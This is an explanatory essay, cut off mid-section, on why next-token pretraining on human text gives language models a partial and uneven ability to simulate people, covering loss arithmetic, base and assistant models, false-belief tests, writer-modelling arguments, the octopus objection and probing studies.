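# Why training on human text gives language models a partial and uneven ability to simulate people

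## What pretraining is and what it means to simulate a person

A large language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and estimates what comes next. Companies and universities train these programs on very large collections of documents, most of them written by people, and usually then turn them into assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude. They can also imitate people, at least some of the time. Researchers have used them to stand in for survey respondents, to play the customer in chatbot tests, and to take psychological tests once given only to children. Hardly any of this was a design goal. One common explanation is that a program cannot predict human writing well without some model of the people who wrote it, so the ability to simulate them is a by-product. "Simulate" here means only producing the words or choices that a given person, character or population would produce,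 and implies nothing about inner experience.

### Next-token prediction and its loss

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Basket" may be a single token, while a rarer word such as "unrepresentative" may take several. At each point in a text, the model computes a score for every token in its fixed vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, a calculation that *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) sets out with code. To produce text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

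Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, and it consists of next-token prediction. At every position in a document, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training software compares these with the token that the writer actually put there and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that this token would have received a higher probability. The measure of error is the loss. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives it in its usual form, which for a single prediction is

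loss = −log p(the token that came next | all the tokens before it)

Training adjusts the model to minimize its average loss over the whole collection of documents. The loss on each token is zero when the model gave the right token a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose many stories in the collection contain the words "Sally went to look for her marble in the", and seven writers in ten continue with "basket" and three in ten with "box". A model that assigns 0.7 to "basket" and 0.3 to "box" has a loss of 0.36 when "basket" comes next and 1.20 when "box" does (using natural logarithms), for an average of 0.61. A more confident model that assigns 0.99 to "basket" and 0.01 to "box" has losses of 0.01 and 4.61, for an average of 1.39. Both models rank "basket" first, but the more confident one is a much worse predictor by this measure.

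The lowest possible loss in this example is 0.61, which the model reaches when its probabilities match the true frequencies, 0.7 and 0.3. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule: lowering the loss is equivalent to reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the distribution of continuations in the training text and the model's probabilities. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to match the full range of what people write in a given context, including rare continuations, rather than to find one best answer. The match would be exact only with unlimited training and data that represent everyone. Real collections of text overrepresent people who write a lot and whose writing ends up online, so even a model that predicted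 such a collection perfectly would not perfectly predict humanity as a whole.

### Base models and assistants

A base model is a model that has only gone through pretraining. It continues documents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on later training, states, "A base model does not answer you." If someone types in a question, the model may continue with an answer, but it may equally continue with more questions, since in exam papers and lists of frequently asked questions one question tends to follow another.

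Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example instructions paired with good responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models, explains that the loss counts only the tokens of the response and ignores those of the user's instruction. This stage therefore trains the model to predict the assistant's side of a conversation but not the human's. Next comes preference tuning, which uses pairs of the model's own answers, each marked with the preferred one. The preference may come from a human or, more often, from a smaller network that predicts human preferences. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks such as solving problems or operating software.

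The two kinds of model differ less sharply in use than in training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a base model can already serve as a rough assistant if its input looks like the transcript of a conversation with a helpful assistant. In 2021, a team did this by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The base model was still predicting text, but the samples made a helpful reply the most probable text.

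Nearly all published tests of how well language models simulate or understand people use post-trained assistants. Kang and colleagues report that most work on human simulation prompts chat models with a description of the person to play. *CogToM* (2026), a large test of social reasoning, covers 22 models. Thirteen have "Chat" or "Instruct" in their names, the rest include GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and the list includes no base model. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) reviewed research on social reasoning in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* and found that 42 of 49 experimental papers had tested at least one GPT-based model. This is weaker evidence, because the early GPT models include base models.

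*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) names several exceptions, groups that chose base models for opinion research because they were concerned that post-training skews the opinions. It adds that one reason such work is rare with leading models is that companies do not release the base versions. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that assistants match human behaviour less well than the base models they came from, so an assistant's poor score may reflect a limit of pretraining or an effect of post-training.

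Base models and assistants also need different prompts. In their survey experiments, Grief-Albert and colleagues gave base models the opening of an interview, including an earlier exchange about the participant's background, and let them continue the participant's side. They instructed the assistants to play a participant with that background. Any comparison between a base model and an assistant is therefore partly a comparison between prompts.

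### Three meanings of "simulating a person"

Researchers use the word "simulation" for at least three different achievements. The least demanding is to write text that a reader would accept as something a person might say, such as a forum post, a customer's complaint, or a line of dialogue. Many different texts would count as successes, and no real person needs to have said any of them.

Predicting what one particular person or character will say or do is harder, because there is an actual answer to get right. Researchers who do this with surveys usually describe a respondent to the model, ask it how that person would answer a question, and count how often its answer matches the respondent's actual answer. The description seriously limits this method. Kang and colleagues point out that a few traits, such as age, region and party, fit an enormous number of people, who differ in everything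 the description leaves out. Two runs from the same description may well produce people who contradict each other, and Kang and colleagues don't consider this a model error, because the experimenter never specified which person to simulate.

The other achievement is to reproduce the spread of answers in a population, including how many people would agree or disagree and which groups would do which. According to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), the research began with this goal. The earliest simulators used real respondents' backgrounds to recover the opinion distributions of many subgroups, without checking whether each simulated respondent matched the real one. Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish emulation, in which the model answers as one individual after another and the researcher adds up the answers, from estimation, in which the model states the percentages directly. A model can estimate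 that 62 percent of a country would agree with a statement without being able to write like someone who lives there.

Success at any one of these does not imply success at the others. Plausibility is the easiest to overrate. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) borrows an older distinction between "believability", meaning output that looks right on inspection, and the accuracy needed for quantitative prediction. It suggests that current simulations may have the first without the second. Typically, the simulations got the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. Kang and colleagues make a related point about variety. A simulator that keeps producing much the same reasonable utterance will look fine to someone who inspects one output at a time, but it is a poor model of a population of users.

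A model can predict individuals more accurately than another model does and still describe the population less accurately. Suppose that 60 of 100 people answer yes to a question and 40 answer no. A model that predicts yes for everyone is right about 60 individuals but misses all the dissent in the population. If a model instead assigns 60 yeses and 40 noes at random, it matches the population exactly but is right about only 52 individuals on average. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored eleven models at both levels on attitudes to party, immigration, religion and a corporate scandal. They found that changes that improved the predictions for individuals sometimes made the population match worse.

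A model can match a survey's overall percentage exactly and still simulate the people in it badly. If two groups are the same size, and 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other say yes, the total is 50 percent. A model that predicts 50 percent for both groups gets the total right but misses their disagreement, and a model that swaps the two groups' percentages also gets the total right. *Population Fidelity* (2026) shows three sets of generated answers that all match a survey's pooled result exactly but can't all be taken as faithful to the people surveyed, and it proposes separate scores for this reason. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found rating distributions that resembled human ones in several respects, but cautions that its comparison did not establish how far the individual responses diverged.

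### Theory of mind and the false-belief tasks

Predicting a particular person often depends on working out what that person thinks is going on. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone who watches a woman search through her purse concludes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. David Premack and Guy Woodruff popularised the term in a 1978 article in which they asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Besides belief, the scheme that Sarıtaş and colleagues adopt for their review includes intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, perception, and the understanding of irony, white lies and other non-literal speech.

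Tests have nevertheless concentrated on beliefs, especially false ones. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, explain why, repeating an argument that Daniel Dennett and others made in their replies to the chimpanzee article. Suppose that chocolate is in the basket and a hungry animal goes looking for food. An observer who knows where the chocolate is can predict that the animal will look in the basket without considering what it believes. Predicting from the facts gives the same answer as predicting from somebody's beliefs unless those beliefs are false.

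In the unexpected-transfer task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, someone moves an object while its owner is away, so the owner has a false belief about where it is. In the best-known version, Sally puts something in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer that she will look in the basket, the child has to keep track of what Sally saw and reason from her outdated belief. Children usually manage this at about age four, while younger ones say the box, where the object really is.

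In the unexpected-contents task, a child learns that a container holds something other than its label or shape suggests, such as a Smarties tube with pencils in it. The child is then asked what a person who has not looked inside will think it contains. To answer correctly, the child must ignore what they know about the contents and reason from the evidence available to the other person, which is only the outside of the tube.

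Both tasks convert easily into text. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reprints the versions that the psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote for language models. In one, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. In the other, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label. Because language models predict the next word, the story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "She believes that the bag is full of", and the researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to "popcorn" and "chocolate". The researcher also uses a control sentence, in which Sam opens the bag and looks, to check whether the model's predictions follow the true contents.

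Psychologists already disagreed about what passing or failing a false-belief test proves when only children took these tests. In *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987) had to test their own explanation, that young children lack a concept, against three more ordinary ones: that the children forget the facts of the story, do not know what people normally expect, or misunderstand the question. Bloom and German think that such demands make failure hard to interpret, and they note that two-year-olds who would fail the task still adjust their requests to what a parent has seen. They regard success as informative, and remark that a chimpanzee that passed would be big news. Success is weaker evidence for a language model, because its training text may well contain many retellings of the Sally and Anne story. Ullman raises this possibility, and researchers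 have since investigated it with slightly altered versions of the stories.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to an ambiguity about what it means to "have" theory of mind. It can mean giving the answers people give, or arriving at them by the kind of computation people use. They compare this to the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and reaches for its own head. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever red appears in view. The robot would pass the test, but we would learn nothing from this about self-recognition in robots or animals.

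Pretraining applies the same loss to every token of every document, and nothing in that loss refers specifically to people, beliefs or populations. Language models' ability to simulate people is partial and uneven, which doesn't fit either of two simple accounts very well. If low loss on human text required a general model of how people think, a model that could name a character's belief should also be able to predict what the character does, and rewording the story should make no difference. If low loss required only a large stock of familiar phrases and situations, the ability should not extend beyond familiar material. An explanation therefore has to cover which parts of simulating people next-token prediction rewards, which parts it leaves out, and how much of the unevenness comes from later training or from the tests themselves.

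## Why predicting human text rewards modelling the writer

What people write depends on what they believe and what they are trying to do. Although the pretraining loss does not refer to beliefs or aims, it can still reward a model for working them out, because they affect which words come next. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People write text, and they have beliefs, desires and intentions when they write it.
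2. These states influence what comes next in the text, beyond what grammar and topic settle.
3. The text so far gives clues to these states, so a predictor that infers and uses them will on average have a lower loss than one that does not.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights in whatever direction lowers the loss.
5. Training therefore favours models that infer something about the writer.

Few people would dispute that writers' intentions affect their words. People disagree about how much of a writer's state of mind anyone could infer from text alone, and about whether models learn to make this inference during training or learn some simpler way to predict text.

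### A model of where text comes from

Andreas (2022) formalized the argument in *Language Models as Agent Models*, and Kang and colleagues still build on his version. He claims first that language models, when predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of other people mentioned in the text. His second claim is that these representations then affect the model's predictions, so that they shape the generated text as a person's state of mind shapes what that person says. The claims are separate, since a network could carry information about a writer without using it. Andreas says explicitly that neither claim implies that language models are human-like in general.

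The formal part starts from the belief–desire–intention model, which Andreas takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs about the current state of the world and desires about future states. From these it forms intentions, and it acts on them. When the intention is to get something across to somebody else, the resulting action is an utterance. Andreas describes the production of a text collection as three random draws, where the sign ~ means "drawn at random from":

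- (B, D) ~ p_agent: a writer with beliefs B and desires D comes out of the population.
- I ~ p_intention(· | B, D): the writer forms a communicative intention I that fits those beliefs and desires.
- U ~ p_utterance(· | I): the writer puts the intention into words, U.

The training collection contains only the words. The writers' beliefs, desires and intentions are latent variables, meaning they shape the text but do not appear in it. Andreas admits that this is a simplification, since emotions also affect what people write, some text has no particular communicative purpose, and computer programs generate some text.

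Someone who knew the writer's state could use it directly to predict the next words. A predictor who does not know it has to average over the possibilities. Kang and colleagues write this average as an integral over all the states a writer might be in. With a limited number of possible authors z, it becomes a sum:

p(next words | text so far) = Σ over z of p(next words | text so far, z) × p(z | text so far)

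For each possible author, the formula weights the probability that they would continue with these words by the probability that they wrote the text so far. The weights follow Bayes' rule, so an author gets more weight the more the text resembles what they would write.

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses the same kind of average and illustrates it with two lines from an old poem in translation: "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." The speaker might be the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók or a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. Ragnar is much more likely to say this, so after these lines a predictor should give him more weight and assign a higher probability to text about battles than to text about brewing coffee.

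Andreas's own example is a text by an odder author, who begins by stating the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Grammar and general knowledge are little help in predicting the rest. The predictor needs some idea of what else a person with this belief would believe, even though the belief is presumably false and very rare in the training text.

The same reasoning applies to the characters people write about. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to track Linda's and David's beliefs separately and consider what the author is likely to have the characters do next.

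The averaging formula is a fact about probabilities and holds whatever happens inside the model. A perfect predictor would give the same probabilities as the average, but it would not have to keep a list of authors and add up their contributions. Only experiments on networks can establish the further claim that a network represents the writer.

### The incoherent encyclopedia

Andreas's own experiment uses an artificial world small enough to check. A committee writes an encyclopedia about a world described by simple propositions such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both, including propositions that contradict each other. Each type makes up a third of the committee. Each article is a list of propositions that its single author believes.

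Andreas generated 10,000 of these articles, each ten propositions long and with no author label, and trained a small recurrent network on them. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, which here was 512 numbers.

He then sampled new articles from the trained network. Of these, 31 percent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 percent with a B-type author, and the other 36 percent only with an O-type author, close to the equal thirds in the training data. He also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity, on the network's state at the fifth token. The probe correctly identified the author type in 98 percent of articles not used in its training. He takes this as evidence that the network inferred the author.

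To find out whether the network also used this information, Andreas set its initial state to the average of its states for A-type articles. The network had not been trained to be controlled this way, but 89 percent of the propositions it then generated were A-type, and the rest were O-type.

A simplified example shows why training rewards a model for tracking the author. Suppose sets A and B each contain ten propositions, with none in common. A-authors choose statements at random from set A, B-authors from set B, and O-authors from all twenty, and any author may repeat a statement. At the start of an article, the three types of author are equally likely, so the first statement is equally likely to come from either set.

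Now suppose that the first two statements both come from set A. A B-author could not have written them. An A-author produces any particular statement from set A with probability 1/10 and an O-author with probability 1/20, so the probabilities of the pair are 1/100 and 1/400. The author is therefore four times as likely to be A-type as O-type, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. An A-author will certainly continue with another statement from set A, and an O-author will do so half the time. The averaging formula gives the probability that the next statement comes from set A:

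0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

A predictor that ignores authors and knows only the overall frequencies stays at 0.5. Measured in bits, which are units of loss with logarithms to base 2, the uncertainty about the set falls from 1 bit to 0.47. It continues to fall for as long as the statements come from set A:

| Statements read, all from set A | Author is A-type | Author is O-type | Next statement is from set A | Uncertainty about the set (bits) |
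|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

Knowing the author does not always help. If the first two statements come from different sets, the author must be O-type, and the next statement is again equally likely to come from either set. One article in six starts this way. Averaged over all articles, the uncertainty about which set the third statement comes from is 0.56 bits. The choice among the ten statements in a set is unpredictable, which adds 3.32 bits. Tracking the author therefore lowers the total loss on the third statement from 4.32 bits to 3.88, about a tenth.

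The same arithmetic helps in judging Andreas's 98 percent. An O-author has a one in sixteen chance of drawing the first five statements all from the same set, and even a perfect guesser would then mistake this author for an A-type or a B-type. Because O-authors write a third of the articles, a perfect guesser would be wrong about 2 percent of the time. If Andreas's setup was close to the simplified one, the network kept practically all the information about the author's type that the text contained.

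So a model can learn a latent variable that would lower its loss, at least when the variable has three values and every statement depends on it. But the encyclopedia's authors have no aims, and their beliefs are just a list of the statements they are willing to make. Andreas acknowledges that real writers do not enumerate random facts. His evidence from larger networks trained on real text is more limited and covers single traits, such as whether a product review is favourable.

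### Simulators and role play

Outside academic publishing, a writer who uses the name janus had developed a broader version of the idea in *Simulators*, an essay posted in September 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The essay compares a model trained on prediction to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does in an exam, but a wrong answer reflects the student's ignorance rather than a failure of the laws. Similarly, janus distinguishes the model, or "simulator", from the people and things in the text it generates, or "simulacra", which can have goals and opinions that the simulator does not have. According to the essay, the loss rewards inference about whatever process produced the text, which may be a single author, an argument between several people or an automatic timestamp.

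The loss rewards realism rather than correctness, so when a writer is mistaken, the model does better if it predicts the mistake. The essay also proposes a "prediction orthogonality thesis": a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence up to its own. A better predictor therefore does not necessarily produce cleverer characters. This makes tests harder to score, because a base model's wrong answer may be a failure of reasoning or a good prediction of someone who would have got it wrong.

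In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) brought the terms "simulator" and "simulacra" into the academic literature to describe chatbots in familiar psychological terms without treating them as human. They say a base model is role-playing when it continues the transcript of a conversation with a helpful assistant, but they think comparing it to an actor is misleading because an actor knows the part in advance. They describe the model as maintaining a "superposition" of all the characters that fit the conversation so far, which narrows as the conversation goes on.

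Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A person playing it thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not have chosen one. It generates each yes or no to fit the answers it has already given. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the beginning. Shanahan and colleagues add that a chatbot could easily avoid this by recording its choice in notes that the user does not see.

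In the averaging formula, the objects that are still possible correspond to the authors who still have some weight. Andreas observes the same thing in generated text. The model starts with no commitment to any set of beliefs, and each token the software picks adds a little information about the speaker. Once the software happens to pick "sentient" in the sentence about rutabagas, the rest of the text has to suit an author who believes that sentence.

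Shanahan and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether a model internally represents the characters it simulates. Their description of the model's behaviour could be apt even if nothing in the network corresponded to a character. Andreas claims that something in the network corresponds to the writer and influences the output, which researchers can test by examining the network's internals. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues have since extended the character view to trained assistants.

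### Whether text alone can teach intent

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. They distinguish form, the observable part of language such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent that someone uses it to convey. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Since the training text contains expressions but no intents, Bender and Koller conclude that it does not provide enough information to learn how the two are related.

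They illustrate the point with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. As long as they exchange trivial news, A may well not notice. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only repeat the kind of thing B said in reply to similar-looking messages, which might be general praise. Later, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give a useful answer, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" with anything.

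Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it produced an irrelevant threat. One answer from such an old model proves little about what is possible in principle. Current assistants would not be a clean test of learning from text alone either, because preference tuning and training on tasks with checkable answers arguably give them more than text to learn from. Bender and Koller accept that some kinds of extra signal could teach some aspects of meaning.

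Bender and Koller also concede that their octopus can predict B's replies and pass for B in familiar conversation, so it already simulates B there. They deny that this would carry over to new situations, because people constantly form new intents about a changing world, and a system that doesn't understand meaning would have to memorize an unlimited number of replies to keep up.

Andreas accepts that training gives a model no direct evidence of anyone's internal state, but he thinks indirect evidence can be enough. If a hidden cause makes each document coherent, it leaves a pattern in the text, and a network can learn to represent the cause from that pattern. Language models learn grammatical structure in much this way, without anyone labelling it. Andreas also thinks contradictions across the training text matter little, because individual documents are mostly coherent. The network recovered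 the author types even though the encyclopedia contradicted itself.

This answers only part of the objection. The network learned which statements A-type authors make together, but it did not learn what a cat is, and the experiment did not test for that. The experiment is good evidence that text contains some usable signal about the states behind it, but it does not show that a model can connect those states to the things they are about. This may not matter much for many kinds of verbal simulation, since a person's answer to a survey question will often fit a pattern in what similar people have written. It matters more in a case like the catapult, where the next words depend on how real objects behave and perhaps nobody has written about anything similar.

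Merrill and colleagues tried to answer the objection with a proof about entailment. One sentence entails another when the second must be true if the first is. In their simplest case, writers choose sentences at random from all those they believe. Sentence x then entails sentence y exactly when a writer who has just said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. For instance, everyone who believes that John has at least two cats also believes that he has a cat, so these writers will choose either sentence equally often. The reverse does not hold, because some people who believe that John has a cat think he has only one, and they will never say that he has at least two. Merrill and colleagues then prove a similar but more complicated result for more realistic writers, who try to be informative and brief, in line with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation.

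According to the proof, a perfect predictor of such writers would contain enough information to determine which sentences entail which, even if it were trained only on text. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) concludes that if judging entailment is all there is to semantics, next-word prediction can in principle teach semantics. Bender and Koller would reject that condition, because they define meaning as a relation between sentences and something outside language, while entailment as the proof extracts it is a relation between sentences.

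### From lower loss to a learned ability

Merrill and colleagues also estimated how much text their test would need if it relied on counting how often sentences occur. Four-word sentences would require about 10^10 sentences of text, roughly the size of the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Ten-word sentences would require about 10^17, ten million times as much. A neural network could in principle need less, because it can generalize to sentences it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues suspected that the networks of 2022 did not estimate the probabilities of rare sentences well enough. Text can therefore contain information that a model would not learn from any realistic amount of training.

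The reward for extracting it may also be small, because training averages the loss over all tokens. In the simplified encyclopedia, where authorship was the only thing to infer, tracking the author reduced the loss on the third statement by about a tenth. In real documents, a model also has grammar, spelling, facts and formatting to learn. Suppose that only one token in a 500-token interview transcript depends on the respondent's politics. That token may be the only one of interest to a researcher who wants to simulate the respondent, but if a better model of the respondent raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the average loss over the transcript falls by only about 0.001 (with natural logarithms).

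A model may also get much of the benefit without representing a writer. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives the example of a text that mentions a nearby bar. The bar affects which words are likely much later in the text, so a predictor that looked only at the last few words might wrongly continue with a three-course menu. This can be described as a hidden context that changes the probabilities of a document's words, or as certain words remaining relevant over long distances. A low loss on such text does not show which description fits the network better. The hidden context in this example is also a place, not a writer. Topic, genre and setting are latent variables too, and they are often easier to infer than a person's beliefs.

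*Simulators* raises the problem that a model may predict its training text well but have learned something that works only on that text. Most text leaves out much of what determined the writer's next word. If the training text also covers only some of the possible situations, many different rules may fit it equally well but give different predictions in new situations. The model might learn a rule that treats the writer as a person with beliefs, or it might learn a large collection of narrower habits.

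Andreas's informal examples are about as uneven as one would expect from this. He gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the story described Pat as never having seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, and added that this was incorrect. In another sample, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also remembers her always making it for them in childhood. Andreas treats such contradictions as failures to model an author with coherent beliefs, and he attributes them to limits in the training data, the length of text a model can take in and the architecture. That version of GPT-3 had already been trained to follow instructions, so neither result is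 clean evidence about pretraining.

More recent models still fall short of the ideal in the formula. Kang and colleagues recommend base models for simulating people, but report that these models sometimes write dialogue that does not belong in the conversation and may lose track of the person's intentions in long exchanges. Imitating a specific writer's style also remains hard for assistants. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), the best performer, Gemini 3 Pro, imitated particular reviewers closely enough for the text to count as theirs in 29 percent of cases with a simple prompt and 36 percent with a more complex one. Post-training may account for some of the assistants' shortfall.

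### People are poor next-token predictors

People are worse than language models at predicting the next token, which suggests that predicting text is quite different from thinking like its writer. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested this with an online game in which sixty participants guessed each next token in passages from the web before seeing it. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29 percent of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56 percent of the time on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model even then, beat every participant. Practice made little difference, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took them about five hours, all scored between 26 and 32 percent.

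Part of this gap exists because people are not used to thinking in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably.

The game also scored only the top guess, whereas training rewards the whole spread of probabilities. In a second experiment, 54 participants saw the true next token beside one that a model had generated, and said how confident they were about which was the true one. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated from these answers that people also do worse than GPT-2's smallest version when scored on probabilities. They are cautious about this result because some players found the scoring confusing and people may be bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

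Shlegeris and colleagues explain the results by the difference between writing and predicting. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. To do this well, a predictor has to devote capacity to any feature that helps with the next token, including features that don't affect whether a reader finds the text coherent. It may also need more facts than one person can remember. And it has to guess from the page what the writer already knows they are about to say.

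The participants presumably understood people far better than GPT-Neo-125M did, yet they were worse at predicting the next token. Much of next-token prediction must therefore depend on something other than understanding people. This result is consistent with the argument that prediction rewards modelling the writer, because a predictor that also understood writers would do better still. But a falling loss is weak evidence of improving simulation, since part of the fall may come from learning rare names, formatting and word frequencies.

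## What has been found inside models about writers, characters and beliefs

Researchers cannot tell from a low loss how a network achieves it, so they have examined the numbers inside. A transformer, the kind of network behind almost all current language models, represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. It processes text in layers, each of which adds something to every token's vector. Some of this comes from attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a model has inferred something about a writer or a character, that information should be somewhere in these vectors.

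### Probes and interventions

A probe is the simplest way to look for it. In its usual form, it calculates

p(yes) = σ(w · x + b)

where x is a vector from the model, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a character has missed an event. The researcher runs many stories through the model, records the vectors, trains the probe on some of the stories and measures its accuracy on the rest. The model itself does not change.

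If most chests in a set of stories end up empty, a probe can score well by always answering "empty", so researchers compare its score with those of simple guesses and of probes on untrained networks. Even a probe that clearly beats these shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes a case in which earlier probes had recovered the state of a simple described world from language models, but an evaluation based on the models' own predictions suggested that the models either did not capture that state or did not use it.

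An intervention directly tests whether a model uses the information. The researcher changes a vector partway through a run, lets the rest of the computation continue, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. This is stronger evidence, because changing information that the model ignores would not affect the output. Damaging a network also changes its output, so the result is convincing only if the effect is specific and a random change of similar size to the vector has little effect. Andreas used both methods in his toy encyclopedia experiment, but the only thing to find there was the type of author.

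### A reviewer's opinion and the contents of a chest

The best-known early case is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) describe in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict each next byte (roughly one character), without labels showing which reviews were favourable. A simple cut-off on this one unit then sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30 percent accuracy, almost as high as the 92.88 percent reached by a classifier with access to all 4,096 units.

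Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. At 1 it praised products such as hammocks and fitted trousers. At −1 it mostly complained, though one negative sample begins by calling the product a great little item. Radford and colleagues suggest that such lapses may reflect the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

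They could not say why the network had put sentiment into a single unit, but they thought it likely that knowing the sentiment helps a great deal in predicting a review. That is the argument of the previous section applied to one trait of a writer, and a fairly shallow one. The representation also depended on the training text. On reviews of businesses, the classifier ended up slightly behind one based on counts of common words and phrases, and Radford and colleagues point out that product reviews don't discuss things like hospitality and atmosphere. (Chat models contain comparable directions for whole personality traits, known as persona vectors, and for the assistant character, known as the Assistant Axis, but these are better discussed together with post-training.)

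To follow what characters believe, a model also has to follow what happens to them and to the things around them. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for this ability in BART and T5, two early transformers pretrained to repair damaged text, a task closely related to next-token prediction. They trained the models further on instructions for draining and mixing beakers of coloured liquid, and on transcripts of a text game with rooms, chests and keys. Many changes in such texts are left unstated, such as a chest becoming empty when a player takes out the key that was its only content.

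In the game, a probe on T5 got everything right for 96.9 percent of the objects and pairs of objects, but guessing each object's most frequent final state, without using a model, gives 81.8 percent. The probe recovered the complete situation 53.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for guessing. With the beakers, it was right for 75.5 percent of single beakers and 14.3 percent of complete situations. Pretraining seems to have contributed most of the ability, since T5 still scored 94.3 percent on objects without any extra training on the game, while the best network trained only on the game scored 81.2 percent.

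Li and colleagues then edited the vectors. They wrote two texts about the same beakers. In the first text someone drains the first beaker, and in the second someone drains the second. They took the vectors for the second beaker from the second text and inserted them into the model's representation of the first text. The edited representation corresponded to both beakers being empty, which neither text described. T5's next instruction then made sense for two empty beakers 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent for the two unedited texts. So T5 used these representations when it generated text. Li and colleagues leave open whether its mistakes also came from them.

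### Probabilities over hidden causes

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, examined whether transformers learn to track probabilities like the author weights in the averaging formula. They use "belief state" to mean the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states of whatever produces the text, not what a character in a story believes.

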